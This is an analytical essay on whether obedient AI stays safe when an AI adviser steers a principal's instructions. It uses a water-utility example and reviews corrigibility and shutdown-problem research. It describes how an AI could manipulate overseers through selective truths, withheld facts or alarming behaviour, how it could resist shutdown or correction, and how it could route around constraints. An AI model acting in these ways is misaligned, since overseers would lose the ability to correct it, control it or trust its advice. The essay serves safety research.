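# What instruction-following still guarantees when an AI adviser shapes the instructions

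## The principal, the executor and the adviser

Instruction-following is the design aim that an artificial intelligence system should do what a particular person or body tells it to do, stop when they say so, and do nothing beyond their instructions. Developers of large language models already train for some version of this, and some AI safety researchers regard it as the most realistic way to keep very capable systems under human control. The usual alternative is value alignment, which aims for a system that uses its own judgment to pursue what is good for people.

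An obedient system is only as safe as its instructions, and the person giving them may rely on an AI to tell her what is happening and what to do about it. In that case, an AI that never acts without orders can still affect events by influencing her orders. How much safety obedience provides therefore depends on what the advising AI can get her to agree to.

The principal is the person or body whose instructions an AI follows. The executor is the AI that carries them out. The adviser is the AI that informs the principal or recommends instructions, and it may be the executor or a separate system.

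The director of a city water authority with two treatment works might use two AI systems. One operates the network on her instructions, opening and closing valves, setting pump speeds and adjusting the chlorine dose. She is the principal and this system is the executor. The other system, the adviser, reads the sensor data, maintenance records and energy prices, and recommends what she should tell the executor to do. It might recommend closing the older treatment works, on the east side, and supplying the eastern districts from the west. This would save money, but it would leave those districts with a single source of water, and reopening the works would take years. The executor will close the works only if she tells it to, and the adviser cannot close them itself. But if she always follows the adviser's recommendations, the adviser has in effect made the decision.

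### Why developers aim for obedience

Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, argued for making obedience the central goal of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. His model of an obedient system is a good employee. An employee asked to raise sales of one product does not do it by ruining the sales of another. One asked to set up a European division shows the boss the possible plans before committing the budget, because each plan closes off options she might want. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". At the water authority, an executor told to cut the energy bill would present the ways of doing so and what each would do to the supply, rather than simply letting the pressure drop overnight, so it would already be giving advice.

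Herd prefers obedience mainly because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a system to act on them without further correction. Obedience postpones that problem. People can question the system, shut it down and re-engineer it while they work out what they want. They can also order it to help find its own faults, so a roughly obedient system might become a more reliably obedient one. This takes time, and Herd assumes months or years between AI at about the human level and AI far above it. He concedes that in a much faster transition the risks might rule the scheme out. He also concedes that an obedient system might manipulate its principal into situations the system prefers, even when she has ordered it not to pursue them directly. He proposes giving it the right questions and standing instructions early, before it is capable enough to manipulate anyone.

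Herd does not call the scheme safe. In an overview of his work, he writes that he would rather see everyone stop building AGI, and that obedient AI allows selfish people to seize control. The director in the example means well, so that last danger does not arise with her, but she could still take bad advice.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a developer's version of the aim in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They do not make instruction-following a single target, but several of the design choices they favour amount to much the same thing. One is corrigibility, which means accepting correction and keeping people informed and in control. Another is bounded autonomy, in which a human issues the commands and the AI carries out well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources. They compare it to a self-driving car, which does all the driving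 while the passenger chooses the destination and can tell it to stop at any point. They also want an AI to ask for approval before consequential actions, partly because a user who follows what the AI is doing may catch misbehaviour that the AI is not yet skilled enough to hide.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that approvals take time and attention, and that users will want fewer interruptions as systems become more reliable. They say these choices help with safety but are not enough on their own. One of their suggestions for corrigible systems is to train an AI to volunteer any information it expects the user would want. The water authority's executor would then tell the director about the cracked pipe even though she had not asked, and she would come to rely on it for such information.

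OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a different reason for obedience. The Model Spec is the company's public account of how its models should behave, and it centres on a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Some rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, hold whatever a user or developer says. An executor trained this way might well refuse an order to poison the water, but no such rule would stop it from closing an old treatment works, which is an ordinary management decision.

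### One system or two

What the director can do about bad advice depends on whose instructions the adviser follows. In the same-system case, one AI is both adviser and executor. It runs the pumps and also advises her on whether to close the eastern works, so an order to advise honestly applies to it in both jobs. If it opens a valve because she told it to, it should for the same reason obey an order to tell her everything that could go wrong with her plan, including what she would rather not hear. Herd relies on this when he treats a request to say what the system really wants and believes as one more instruction to follow.

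The order is only as effective as the training behind it. Herd notes that it does nothing if the system is deceptive at its core, and that careless training could produce an AI that does what its principal asks but does not answer her questions honestly. An AI's record of operating valves correctly for years is therefore weak evidence that its answers are honest. OpenAI makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and it acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Honest advice can also be wrong, and a system that sincerely reports a bad forecast has still obeyed the order.

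When the adviser is separate from the executor, the director's authority over the executor gives her none over the adviser. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* warns that success in training faithful, obedient AIs would not guarantee that every AI is obedient, or that the obedient ones receive good instructions. If the water authority buys its advice from an outside firm, the director could order something disastrous on that firm's recommendation even if the executor is flawless.

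A separate adviser can fail the director in several ways, which call for different remedies. It may be mistaken. Shah and colleagues use "mistakes" for harm that an AI causes without knowing that it will, and they expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of it. The adviser may also be badly trained, so that it knowingly works against what its developer intended. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, and their example is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, which human scrutiny fails to catch. Or the adviser may be loyal to someone else. If the firm that supplies it also sells pumps for the western works, the adviser may recommend closing the eastern works because its owner told it to favour plans that sell pumps. Such an adviser is not misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, because it obeys its principal, who is not the director,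 and does what its developer intends.

This could happen without anyone breaking OpenAI's rules. Developers who build on its models may steer a model's point of view through explicit instructions, within safety limits. OpenAI wants any change of factual stance to be explicit so that it stays transparent, but when a vendor writes the instruction into its product, the director may never see it. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT.

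The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The authority might run two copies of the same model, one as executor and one as adviser, and both would share any flaw left by their training. The cases differ in whether the adviser would follow the director's order if somebody else gave it a conflicting one. If it would, an instruction to advise honestly has some effect on the adviser; otherwise, she has to judge the advice by other means.

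### Formal and real authority

The director may have the right to decide without controlling the decision. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose merits neither knows at the start, and each can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project that suits her best, which is worth B to her. If she fails and he succeeds, he proposes the project that suits him best, and she approves it because she might pick something worse herself. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected gain, before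 the cost of her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. Suppose the director finds out for herself in a fifth of her decisions (E = 0.2) and the adviser in nine-tenths (e = 0.9). The adviser's proposal then goes through in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all decisions. If α = 0.6 is simply the chance that both prefer the same project, then in about 29% of all decisions she approves a plan she would not have chosen had she known what the adviser knew, even though she has kept all her formal rights. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate's real authority grows when the superior has too much to oversee or when decisions are urgent.

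In this model, it makes sense for the superior to approve without investigating because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which one possible project would harm her. She can then refuse to sign until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful one, provided she can check his evidence.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating, deferring

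Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it immediately and at no cost, and soft if she cannot. They treat soft information as only a suggestion about what to choose. This distinction helps sort out the ways an adviser can affect a decision.

An adviser informs the director when it gives her facts and leaves the conclusion to her. Pressure readings from the eastern mains are close to hard information, since her engineers can compare them with the gauges. Persuasion is broader and covers any attempt to change a belief or choice by communication. An adviser that gives its reasons for closing the eastern works is persuading her, which is legitimate, though much of its case will be soft because nobody can check a ten-year demand forecast today. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving her or bypassing her judgment. The adviser would manipulate her if it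 left out a report that the western works failed in the last drought, or marked its recommendation urgent when it could wait a month.

The director can defer to the adviser even if it does nothing to encourage her. She defers when she accepts a recommendation because the previous forty turned out well, without weighing this one. She may be right to do so if the earlier decisions were of the same sort, but forty good recommendations on pump schedules are weaker evidence than they seem that the adviser is right about closing a treatment works.

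Steering means shaping advice so that the principal gives the instructions the adviser wants, and it can use any of these. An adviser can steer with only true statements by choosing which ones the director hears, and at some point the selection becomes deceptive. That point is hard to identify, and looking inside the system may not settle it. Shah and colleagues expect advanced chat models to represent many concepts about how their output affects a user's beliefs. They think most of these concepts will be harmless or useful, and that the malicious ones may be hard to separate from the rest.

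An adviser with aims of its own also has a reason to leave the director uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate with no right to decide gains from helping his superior learn more only if β is greater than e. Again, e is his own chance of being informed, and β is the share of his best possible payoff that he gets when she makes the choice that suits her. An adviser that nearly always knows the answer has an e close to 1, so it would gain from a well-informed director only if the plans she prefers were almost as good for it as its own. The result assumes that the adviser has a stake in the outcome, as the pump seller's does, because an adviser without one gains nothing by keeping her uninformed.

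### Three limits on an adviser

An AI that acted on its own judgment could shut the valves the same night it concluded that the eastern works should close. An obedient executor waits for an instruction, so an adviser that favours closure has to get the director to give one. People who consider obedience important say this requirement limits the adviser in three ways.

- **Persuasion is slower than action.** Before any valve moves, the adviser has to make its case to the director, answer her questions and wait while she consults her engineers.
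- **It leaves a record.** The recommendation, the forecasts behind it and her replies stay in the authority's files, where an auditor can read them after a shortage.
- **The principal's endorsement bounds it.** The adviser may talk the director into closing an old treatment works, but she will not agree to cut off the city's hospitals, however good the argument sounds.

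## What obedience guarantees, and the human judgment it depends on

Requiring the principal's endorsement protects her only if she would refuse plans that harm her. Researchers who have tried to define safe obedience precisely therefore also require the AI to leave the judgment of the people in charge intact, which limits what it may tell them.

### Corrigibility and the ban on manipulation

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the definition of a corrigible system that later formal work starts from. Such a system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it creates new systems. Obedience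 is enough to meet the requirement to accept shutdown, but the ban on manipulation goes further because it covers everything the system tells people before they decide.

Read literally, the ban protects only the system's programmers, so the pump seller's adviser could be perfectly corrigible towards the seller and still mislead the director on its behalf.

Soares and colleagues explain why a system might manipulate the people who oversee it. Suppose it maximises one measure of success, U, and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise another, U*. If they notice, they will change it, and it will then do worse by U. The system therefore gains by making them believe that they wanted U. Penalising deception would leave this incentive in place, they argue, so the system would look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of deception does not cover. They compare the penalty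 to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer a system that never looks for ways to manipulate its programmers. The objection is especially strong for an adviser, which can steer people with true statements alone.

Soares and colleagues study a simple version of the problem with a shutdown button. The system acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the system acts again, getting a reward c for shutting down if they pressed. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 for finishing its work undisturbed, and the programmers will press half the time. Misleading them would cut that chance to a tenth but reduce the reward for the work to 9. The system's expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c if it is honest and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c if it misleads them, so it misleads them whenever c is below 7.75. If it can also raise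 the chance of a press to nine-tenths, with the same reduction in the reward for the work, it does so whenever c is above 10.25, perhaps by behaving alarmingly on purpose. Soares and colleagues set c equal to what the system could get by carrying on, here 10, which makes it indifferent to the button. This method, called utility indifference, has faults, and they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

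### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked when a system that obeys shutdown requests is good for the person making them. In their model, the shutdown problem, an AI makes two decisions. The first may affect what the human knows or wants. The human then asks for shutdown (H = 0) or does not (H = 1). The AI's second decision is whether to shut down (S = 0) or continue, and the human ends up better or worse off by an amount U.

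Their running example is a highly capable chatbot that its makers trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of the users gain 1 if the conversation continues, the other half lose 1, and everyone gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If the chatbot does not manipulate its users, each of them asks for the option that is better for them. If it does, every request flips, so users who would benefit from continuing ask it to stop, and those who would be better off stopping ask it to continue.

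A chatbot that does not manipulate its users and obeys every request gives them an average utility of 1/2, because it continues only for those who gain. Under Carey and Everitt's formulas, a chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys every request gives them an average of −1/2, because it talks only to the people it harms.

They also consider a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel, so the users again get 1/2 on average. But a user who only wanted to be obeyed would get −1. Users can therefore have either benefit or control without the other.

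### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" comes from causal modelling and means that the request, H, is set to "shut down" regardless of what the human would otherwise have asked. An obedient AI then shuts down (S = 0) with certainty, even if the human would never have made that request in practice. Shutdown includes any other systems the AI has set to work.

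A human is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. In symbols, E[U | pa] < E[U with S = 0 | pa] implies H = 0, where pa stands for everything that reaches her before she decides. The expectation uses the AI's actual behaviour, which may differ from her impression of it. If an adviser praises every plan, its praise carries no information, so a vigilant human gives it no weight. Vigilance also permits needless stops, so a person who always asks for shutdown is vigilant.

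Caution means that shutting down does no harm on average, or E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Carey and Everitt add this condition because an AI could satisfy the other two by making itself indispensable. If only the executor knew how to keep the pressure up across the city, a vigilant director would leave it running even if it behaved badly, because stopping it would be worse.

They call an AI's way of behaving, its policy, "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Their Proposition 6 is that any such policy is beneficial, which means that U is at least 0 in expectation. The proof is short:

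1. Take every state of knowledge the human might be in when she decides, and separate those in which continuing is worse than stopping from the rest.
2. In the states where continuing is worse, vigilance means that she asks for shutdown, and obedience means that the AI shuts down. She gets exactly what shutting down is worth.
3. In every other state, continuing is by definition worth at least as much as shutting down.
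4. Weighting the states by their probabilities and adding them up gives E[U] ≥ E[U with S = 0].
5. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0.

The argument uses obedience only at step 2, after the human has made a request. If she fails to make the request, the AI's obedience doesn't help her, and the proof sets no limit on her loss.

### One plan and three directors

Suppose the western treatment works has a 0.6 probability of coping with the next drought. Closing the eastern works is worth +1 to the water authority if the western works copes and −4 if it does not, so the expected value of closing it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1. Keeping it open is worth 0. Even if the executor obeys perfectly, the result the director gets depends on what she knows.

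| Director | If the western works would cope (0.6) | If it would fail (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully informed | Closes the eastern works: +1 | Keeps it open: 0 | 0.6 |
| Unadvised | Keeps it open: 0 | Keeps it open: 0 | 0 |
| Misled into thinking the plan is sound | Closes it: +1 | Closes it: −4 | −1 |

An inspector who examined only the executor would find the same flawless conduct in each case. The unadvised director is vigilant because she knows only the odds and refuses the plan based on them. The misled director is not vigilant. Her adviser would have recommended closure whether or not the western works could cope, so its recommendation left the plan's value at −1, and she went ahead anyway.

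The guarantee sets only a minimum. If the adviser withholds the drought forecast, the director is still vigilant and the policy is still beneficial in Carey and Everitt's sense, but she does 0.6 worse than she would with an honest adviser. Ignoring all advice is safe, but she would also forgo the gains from honest advice. If she must either take the adviser at its word or ignore it, taking its word is better on these numbers when the chance that it is honest is above 62.5%.

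### When the principal changes her mind

A policy can be good for someone and still leave her no control, as the chatbot that inverted every request did. Carey and Everitt therefore also examine non-obstruction, an idea from Alexander Turner that concerns what would happen if the human changed her mind. After a dry summer, the director might come to value spare capacity more than savings. An AI is non-obstructive if, under each such change in what she wants and how she makes her requests, letting it run is at least as good for her as shutting it down.

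Their Theorem 14 is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves the human vigilant. Caution is not required because the comparison is with shutdown, however good or bad shutdown is. One direction follows from Proposition 6. A change of mind does not affect obedience, which concerns what the AI does once she asks it to stop, and the theorem considers only changes that keep her vigilant, so the first four steps of the earlier proof still hold.

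For the other direction, Carey and Everitt suppose that vigilance sometimes lapses, however rarely. They construct values under which the human suffers a penalty exactly when the AI continues and she ought to have stopped it. They can make this penalty large enough that the AI is worse for her than shutdown. They make a similar construction for an AI that sometimes disobeys.

Under the theorem, an adviser that occasionally disables the director's judgment is thus as serious a problem as an executor that occasionally ignores her orders. This is the best formal argument for binding both, but it is a worst-case argument. It shows that a rare lapse would be disastrous under some values, and the lapse may do less harm under the director's own.

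### What the guarantee lets through

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions are weaker than Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation. A cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or silence to avoid shutdown. It can still influence the human's mood, her preferences and her instructions about other things, as long as letting it continue is worth more to her overall than stopping it. In their example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. At the water authority, an adviser might save 3 on pumping and talk the director into a closure that leaves her 1 worse off. She is still 2 better off with the adviser, so a vigilant director keeps it running.

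The loophole arises partly because the model lets the human only allow the AI to continue or stop it altogether. A real director could take the pumping advice and refuse the closure, but she would then have to be vigilant about each recommendation separately, which is much more demanding. Carey and Everitt defend the restriction by arguing that solving the one-instruction case is probably key to solving the general one, and that a long interaction can be treated as a series of one-instruction cases.

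An AI can also manipulate its operator without aiming to change her instruction. In another of their examples, the move that manipulates the operator also scores better on the AI's ordinary task. An AI with utility indifference makes that move even though it gains nothing from her being wrong about shutdown. It then obeys her mistaken instruction, and she ends up with −1/4 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. Similarly, an adviser with no preference about what the director decides may still mislead her if, for example, its developer rewards it for advice that sounds confident.

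A more basic difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true values, which nobody can write down. Carey and Everitt point out that a developer who could write them down would have little need for instructions, since it could build an AI to pursue those values directly. Obedience requires only that the AI understand what shutdown is. Even that can be hard, since abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, but a developer can at least specify obedience and test for it, while it can test for vigilance only indirectly. It is also unclear whether the director is vigilant if an adviser gradually persuades her to stop caring about spare capacity and she then sincerely approves the closure. The answer depends on which of her values count as the true ones.

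Carey and Everitt suggest several partial substitutes. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human. Developers could train an AI to spell out the consequences of its plans, remove its incentives to lie, or use tools that inspect its internal workings to detect lying. Some of these proposals would use more AI advice to support the principal's judgment, on which safety depends. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

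Carey and Everitt's condition also depends on both the AI and the particular human. Soares and colleagues' definition partly concerns what a system attempts, so in principle it is a property of the system alone. Carey and Everitt define theirs by behaviour and its consequences, which makes it easier to test, but a result from one person does not carry over to the next. An experienced engineer may stay vigilant when using an adviser while the accountant who succeeds her does not, even if it gives them both the same advice.

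### Binding a separate adviser

Carey and Everitt model a single AI and a single shutdown instruction, with no separate adviser. They do not extend the model to give the AI's first decision to an adviser and its second to an executor. The proof of Proposition 6 appears to hold under this extension, since none of its steps depends on who made the first decision. The extension does change who has to meet the conditions. The executor's developer can make the executor obedient, but vigilance depends on the adviser and on whatever else reaches the director. If nobody constrains the adviser, the −1 in the table is possible even with a perfect executor.

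Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves in a related model that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since a corrigible assistant can have negative value for the human and a beneficial one can be incorrigible. This model is closer to instruction-following than Carey and Everitt's, because a corrigible assistant proposes an action and waits for the human to approve or refuse it.

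Nayebi gives the assistant five aims, in order of priority: to wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid effects that close off later options, and do its task. The aims are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a lie. Under this design, honest advice is a separate requirement that obedience does not guarantee.

The truthfulness test requires every sentence the assistant utters to follow from the actual state of the world and what the assistant has observed. An assistant can pass by staying silent or by giving a slanted selection of true sentences. Nayebi relies on the aversion to irreversible effects to block true statements that mislead the human towards an irreversible outcome. That might protect the eastern works, which would take years to reopen. It would protect less against a bad decision that the director could undo at moderate cost, such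 as running the pumps at the wrong hours all summer.

Even with these aims in place, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant to prove that she benefits. The proofs allow for errors in what the assistant has learned and in how it plans, but make no similar allowance for errors in the human's judgment.

### What survives when judgment fails

If the director has accepted a bad recommendation, an obedient executor still leaves her with some protection.

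- A stop order works if somebody gives it. Obedience does not depend on the reason for the request, so the director can halt the closure halfway through, and so can her successor.
- Nothing happens without an instruction. While the director is undecided or away, the eastern works stays open, and the adviser cannot get more from the executor than she has the power to order. This is no help when the harm lies in doing nothing. An adviser could persuade her to leave a cracked pipe alone, and the executor would leave it alone.
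- Reversible acts can be reversed, because the executor will open a valve as readily as it closed it.

Reversibility can help a good deal. Suppose the authority mothballs the eastern works instead of dismantling it, and this cuts the loss in the bad case from 4 to 1. The misled director's expected result is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so a plan that was bad for her becomes mildly good although her judgment is no better. She gains on average as long as the loss is below 1.5.

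All of this depends on somebody noticing the mistake and giving a new instruction. The adviser that recommended closing the works may also report on how the closure is going, and it can argue against reopening as persuasively as it argued for closing.

### The principal's control as the only aim

Another response is to give the AI no reason to steer. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training AI systems whose single overriding objective is to empower a designated principal to understand, guide, correct and control them. Such a system would accept shutdown or modification without resisting, deceiving or manipulating her. It would volunteer its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws, and ask for guidance before doing anything irreversible or ambiguous. Its actions would be easy to abort and reverse, and understandable to someone who took the time to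 think about them. If told to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what methods, and would assure the principal that she can change or halt the objective at any time.

The proposal comes close to what Soares and colleagues asked for, a system that never looks for ways around its overseers. An adviser with no aims about the eastern works gains nothing by persuading the director to close it. But an adviser can mislead without meaning to, so its duty to disclose its own uncertainties and flaws matters as much as its lack of a motive to mislead.

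A system with no other aim also has no scruples of its own. In the training examples that Potham and Harms offer, an AI fails if it gives edible cans to a food bank after its principal tells it to throw away the food in the pantry, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Safety then depends almost entirely on the principal, and Potham and Harms call for certification of principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. The design also would not protect the director from the pump seller's adviser, which would be devoted to keeping itself under the pump seller's control.

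Potham and Harms present a vision and a research agenda, with no results. They hypothesize that an AI trained for corrigibility might find it useful to become more corrigible, so that small errors in training would tend to correct themselves. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed up the idea. He called the approach "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing the development of more capable AI would be much wiser, if it were possible.

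## Two opposed views of what obedience is worth against a persuasive adviser

Once the executor obeys and stops on command, the adviser can affect the valves only through the director. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much protection this gives. Some think a system that needs a person's agreement is much safer than one that does not, even if the system is far cleverer than the person. Others think a capable adviser would get the director to agree to almost anything it wanted, so whoever controls the advice also controls the executor. Both arguments come mostly from essays and forum posts, several of which address a slightly different question.

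### The case for agreement as a safeguard

If the adviser obeys the director, she can give it orders about the advice itself. Herd would have a principal begin by instructing the system to tell the truth. She would then question it and use interpretability methods, which examine a neural network's internal computations, to find out what it understands by "the truth". She would tell it to check with her before doing anything consequential and to run internal reviews that predict a plan's effects. Before relying on a command, she would ask how the system would interpret it. She would also keep asking how its training might have gone wrong, and repeat these steps as it became more capable.

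These orders need not work perfectly at the start. Herd thinks that if the system roughly tries to do what the director says and roughly understands honesty, she can use that partial honesty to find and correct its other faults, provided she is careful and its abilities grow slowly enough. For example, she might learn in the first month that it reports the most likely forecast as if it were certain, and tell it to give the range instead. The fault would do much more damage if she discovered it only after closing a treatment works.

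She can treat manipulation the same way. She orders the adviser not to manipulate her, ranks that order above the rest, and asks it how it understands manipulation so that they can agree on a definition. Language models already understand the everyday concept fairly well, so nobody has to write a formal definition. This is attractive because Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition refers to the human's true values, which nobody can write down either.

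Herd also points out that people in charge can ask an AI for analysis that helps them decide, instead of just taking or refusing its advice. A bare recommendation to close the eastern works gives the director little to check. If she asks for the three assumptions it most depends on, she can take them to her engineers.

One objection is that an order cannot repair a fault in how the system treats orders. If the adviser gives earlier instructions priority over later ones, it will ignore a later order to change that priority, because the order conflicts with what came first. If training has instead given it the goal of following as many instructions as possible, it might disobey a few awkward ones today to reach a position where it can have itself given trillions of easy ones. If the director asked either system whether it was waiting for a chance to act against her, it might well say no, since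 a false answer would sacrifice little and protect a large later gain.

People who favour the approach reply that a system would have to be far off target to behave like this, and that its makers would have time to experiment while they could still rebuild it. The two sides therefore disagree about how close to obedience a system must start for its principal to be able to correct the rest. They also disagree about what developers will look for. Developers tend to work on failures they have seen, and they would see none in a system that behaves well until it can win.

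In his 2025 follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd still prefers instruction-following to value alignment for the first AGI, and he thinks developers are even more likely to try it, but he expects it to be harder than he first thought. One reason is that current training rewards a system for fulfilling the last instruction it received. A system that cared about this above all would resist any change of instruction, because a change would stop it from finishing. He suggests giving the system a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to future instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. He would perhaps add instructions against coercing the principal into giving particular orders. He admits that the list feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that current models can already rank several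 goals fairly well.

The ranking would help with an adviser. If the director has told it to cut the energy bill, and finishing that job ranks third, it has less reason to stop her from changing her mind. But developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* warns that a system with a memory may reason about how these goals fit together and reach unpredictable conclusions. It also says that the approach anchors safety to "notoriously unreliable systems: humans", whose instructions may be foolish or malicious. A persuasive adviser adds another way for the instructions to go wrong, so this concession partly supports the opposing view.

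In an essay he wrote in a personal capacity shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason for confidence. The essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that AI systems built with current methods will have strange, inhuman drives, and that such drives in a very powerful system would be fatal to everyone. Carlsmith accepts this for a system that reshaped the whole future according to its own values, because extreme optimisation would magnify any small error in them. He thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions safely.

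The most important motives in such a system are those that make it reject what Carlsmith calls rogue behaviour, which includes resisting shutdown and taking over the world. These motives concern actions more than long-term outcomes. The system rejects any action that does not follow its instructions, even when obeying now means it will obey less later, for example because the instruction is to shut down.

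Carlsmith argues that motives of this sort can be somewhat wrong and still be good enough. An image classifier may label ordinary photographs of cats reliably even if its concept of a cat is odd enough that specially altered pictures fool it when they would not fool a person. The oddities are more likely to matter if a program uses the same concept to produce the most catlike image possible, because that pushes the concept to its extreme. Rejecting rogue options is more like labelling photographs. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but departs from it in some other cases. Such an AI could be safe if the two agreed in the cases it met, just as two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy.

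Carlsmith writes about AI systems in general, not advisers specifically. If he is right, the director's adviser has to recognise and reject plans to mislead her, but it does not have to share her view of what the city's water supply is for. It would also follow that the developer can get the adviser's concept of misleading slightly wrong without disaster.

He concedes several weaknesses, and they matter more for an adviser than for an executor. One is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, which resembles the objection that Soares and colleagues raised to penalising deception. A system working hard towards a long-term result tends to find a route that its constraints do not cover, and for an adviser with an aversion to lying that route is selective truth. Another is the weight given to the constraint. If it is too light, the system will break the constraint when the stakes are high, but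 too heavy a weight makes the system too cautious to be useful, like an adviser that will not call a plan cheaper in case this influences her.

In an earlier essay in the series, on giving AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith considers whether people can write instructions that rule out the behaviour they fear. He is optimistic about flagrant cases, such as killing people, sabotaging research or hacking into data centres, because almost any reasonable instruction forbids them if the system reads it with common sense. If an AI does take over the world, he expects it to have disobeyed its instructions rather than found a loophole in them. But he makes an exception for certain kinds of manipulation and deception, which may be hard even to identify.

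The same essay gives two reasons why developers would struggle to train manipulation away. If the people who grade a model's answers cannot tell that it is lying, they may reward the lies. A system that is good enough at manipulation may also be dangerous to talk to for long, which makes it hard to test safely. Carlsmith's tolerance for imperfect motives is therefore most convincing for the executor, whose misconduct would usually be obvious, such as opening a valve without an order, and less convincing for an adviser, which could go wrong in the cases he sets aside.

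### What an adviser can offer, and whom else the director can ask

The rest of the case for agreement as a safeguard concerns the person who has to be persuaded. Much of what looks like persuasion between people is exchange. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) discuss a list of factors that make persuasion effective, drawn from earlier research by Hovland and colleagues. The factors include the listener's trust in the communicator, the listener's view of the communicator's intentions, and the communicator's ability to offer incentives such as money. The emotional force of the message and the listener's existing inclinations also matter, and the effect may not last.

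An employer offers a salary, a car dealer offers a test drive, and a friend's request works partly because a refusal would hurt the friend. An adviser that can only talk has none of these means of persuasion, and the director can close her laptop without upsetting anyone. If such means account for most persuasion between people, greater intelligence may add less to an adviser's persuasiveness than one would expect, just as a chess program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

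Dealing with the same person repeatedly also discourages lying. An adviser caught in a lie loses credibility for every later recommendation, while strangers who will never return get little credence anyway. The most dependable way to keep winning the director's agreement is to find plans that serve her, and she should want an adviser who is held to such plans. But this argument assumes that she finds out about the lies, and she might need ten years to discover that a ten-year demand forecast was dishonest.

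The director can also ask other people. Ministers have always relied on technical experts who exaggerate the threats their own field studies or let their politics influence their advice. Ministers trust some of these experts too much and others too little, which does harm, but democracies have survived it. People who stand to lose by a decision usually complain. At the water authority, the engineer who runs the eastern works has a strong reason to look for flaws in a plan to close them. The director could also hire an adviser from a competing vendor to attack the first one's case, or telephone a city that has already closed a works. Any of these might reveal the fact her adviser left out.

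Societies learn to resist deception, so a new confidence trick stops working once enough people have heard of it, unlike a software flaw, which remains until somebody fixes it. People who expect AI persuasion to have limited effects often rely on this argument, and they think anyone who tries to gain power by persuasion alone will meet growing resistance.

### The case that the advice controls the executor

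The opposing case does not require an AI that can make anybody do anything. Predictions about AI persuasion range from systems about as good as a decent salesman, to systems that match the most charismatic leaders in history, to systems that could trigger any action by finding the right words or sounds. The strongest doubts are about the last kind. Simulating a particular brain well enough to control it may be impossible in practice, and hypnosis appears to work only on willing subjects.

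The water authority's adviser only has to convince the director that the western works will cope with a drought, which may even be true. It doesn't have to convince her of anything as far-fetched as one and one making three.

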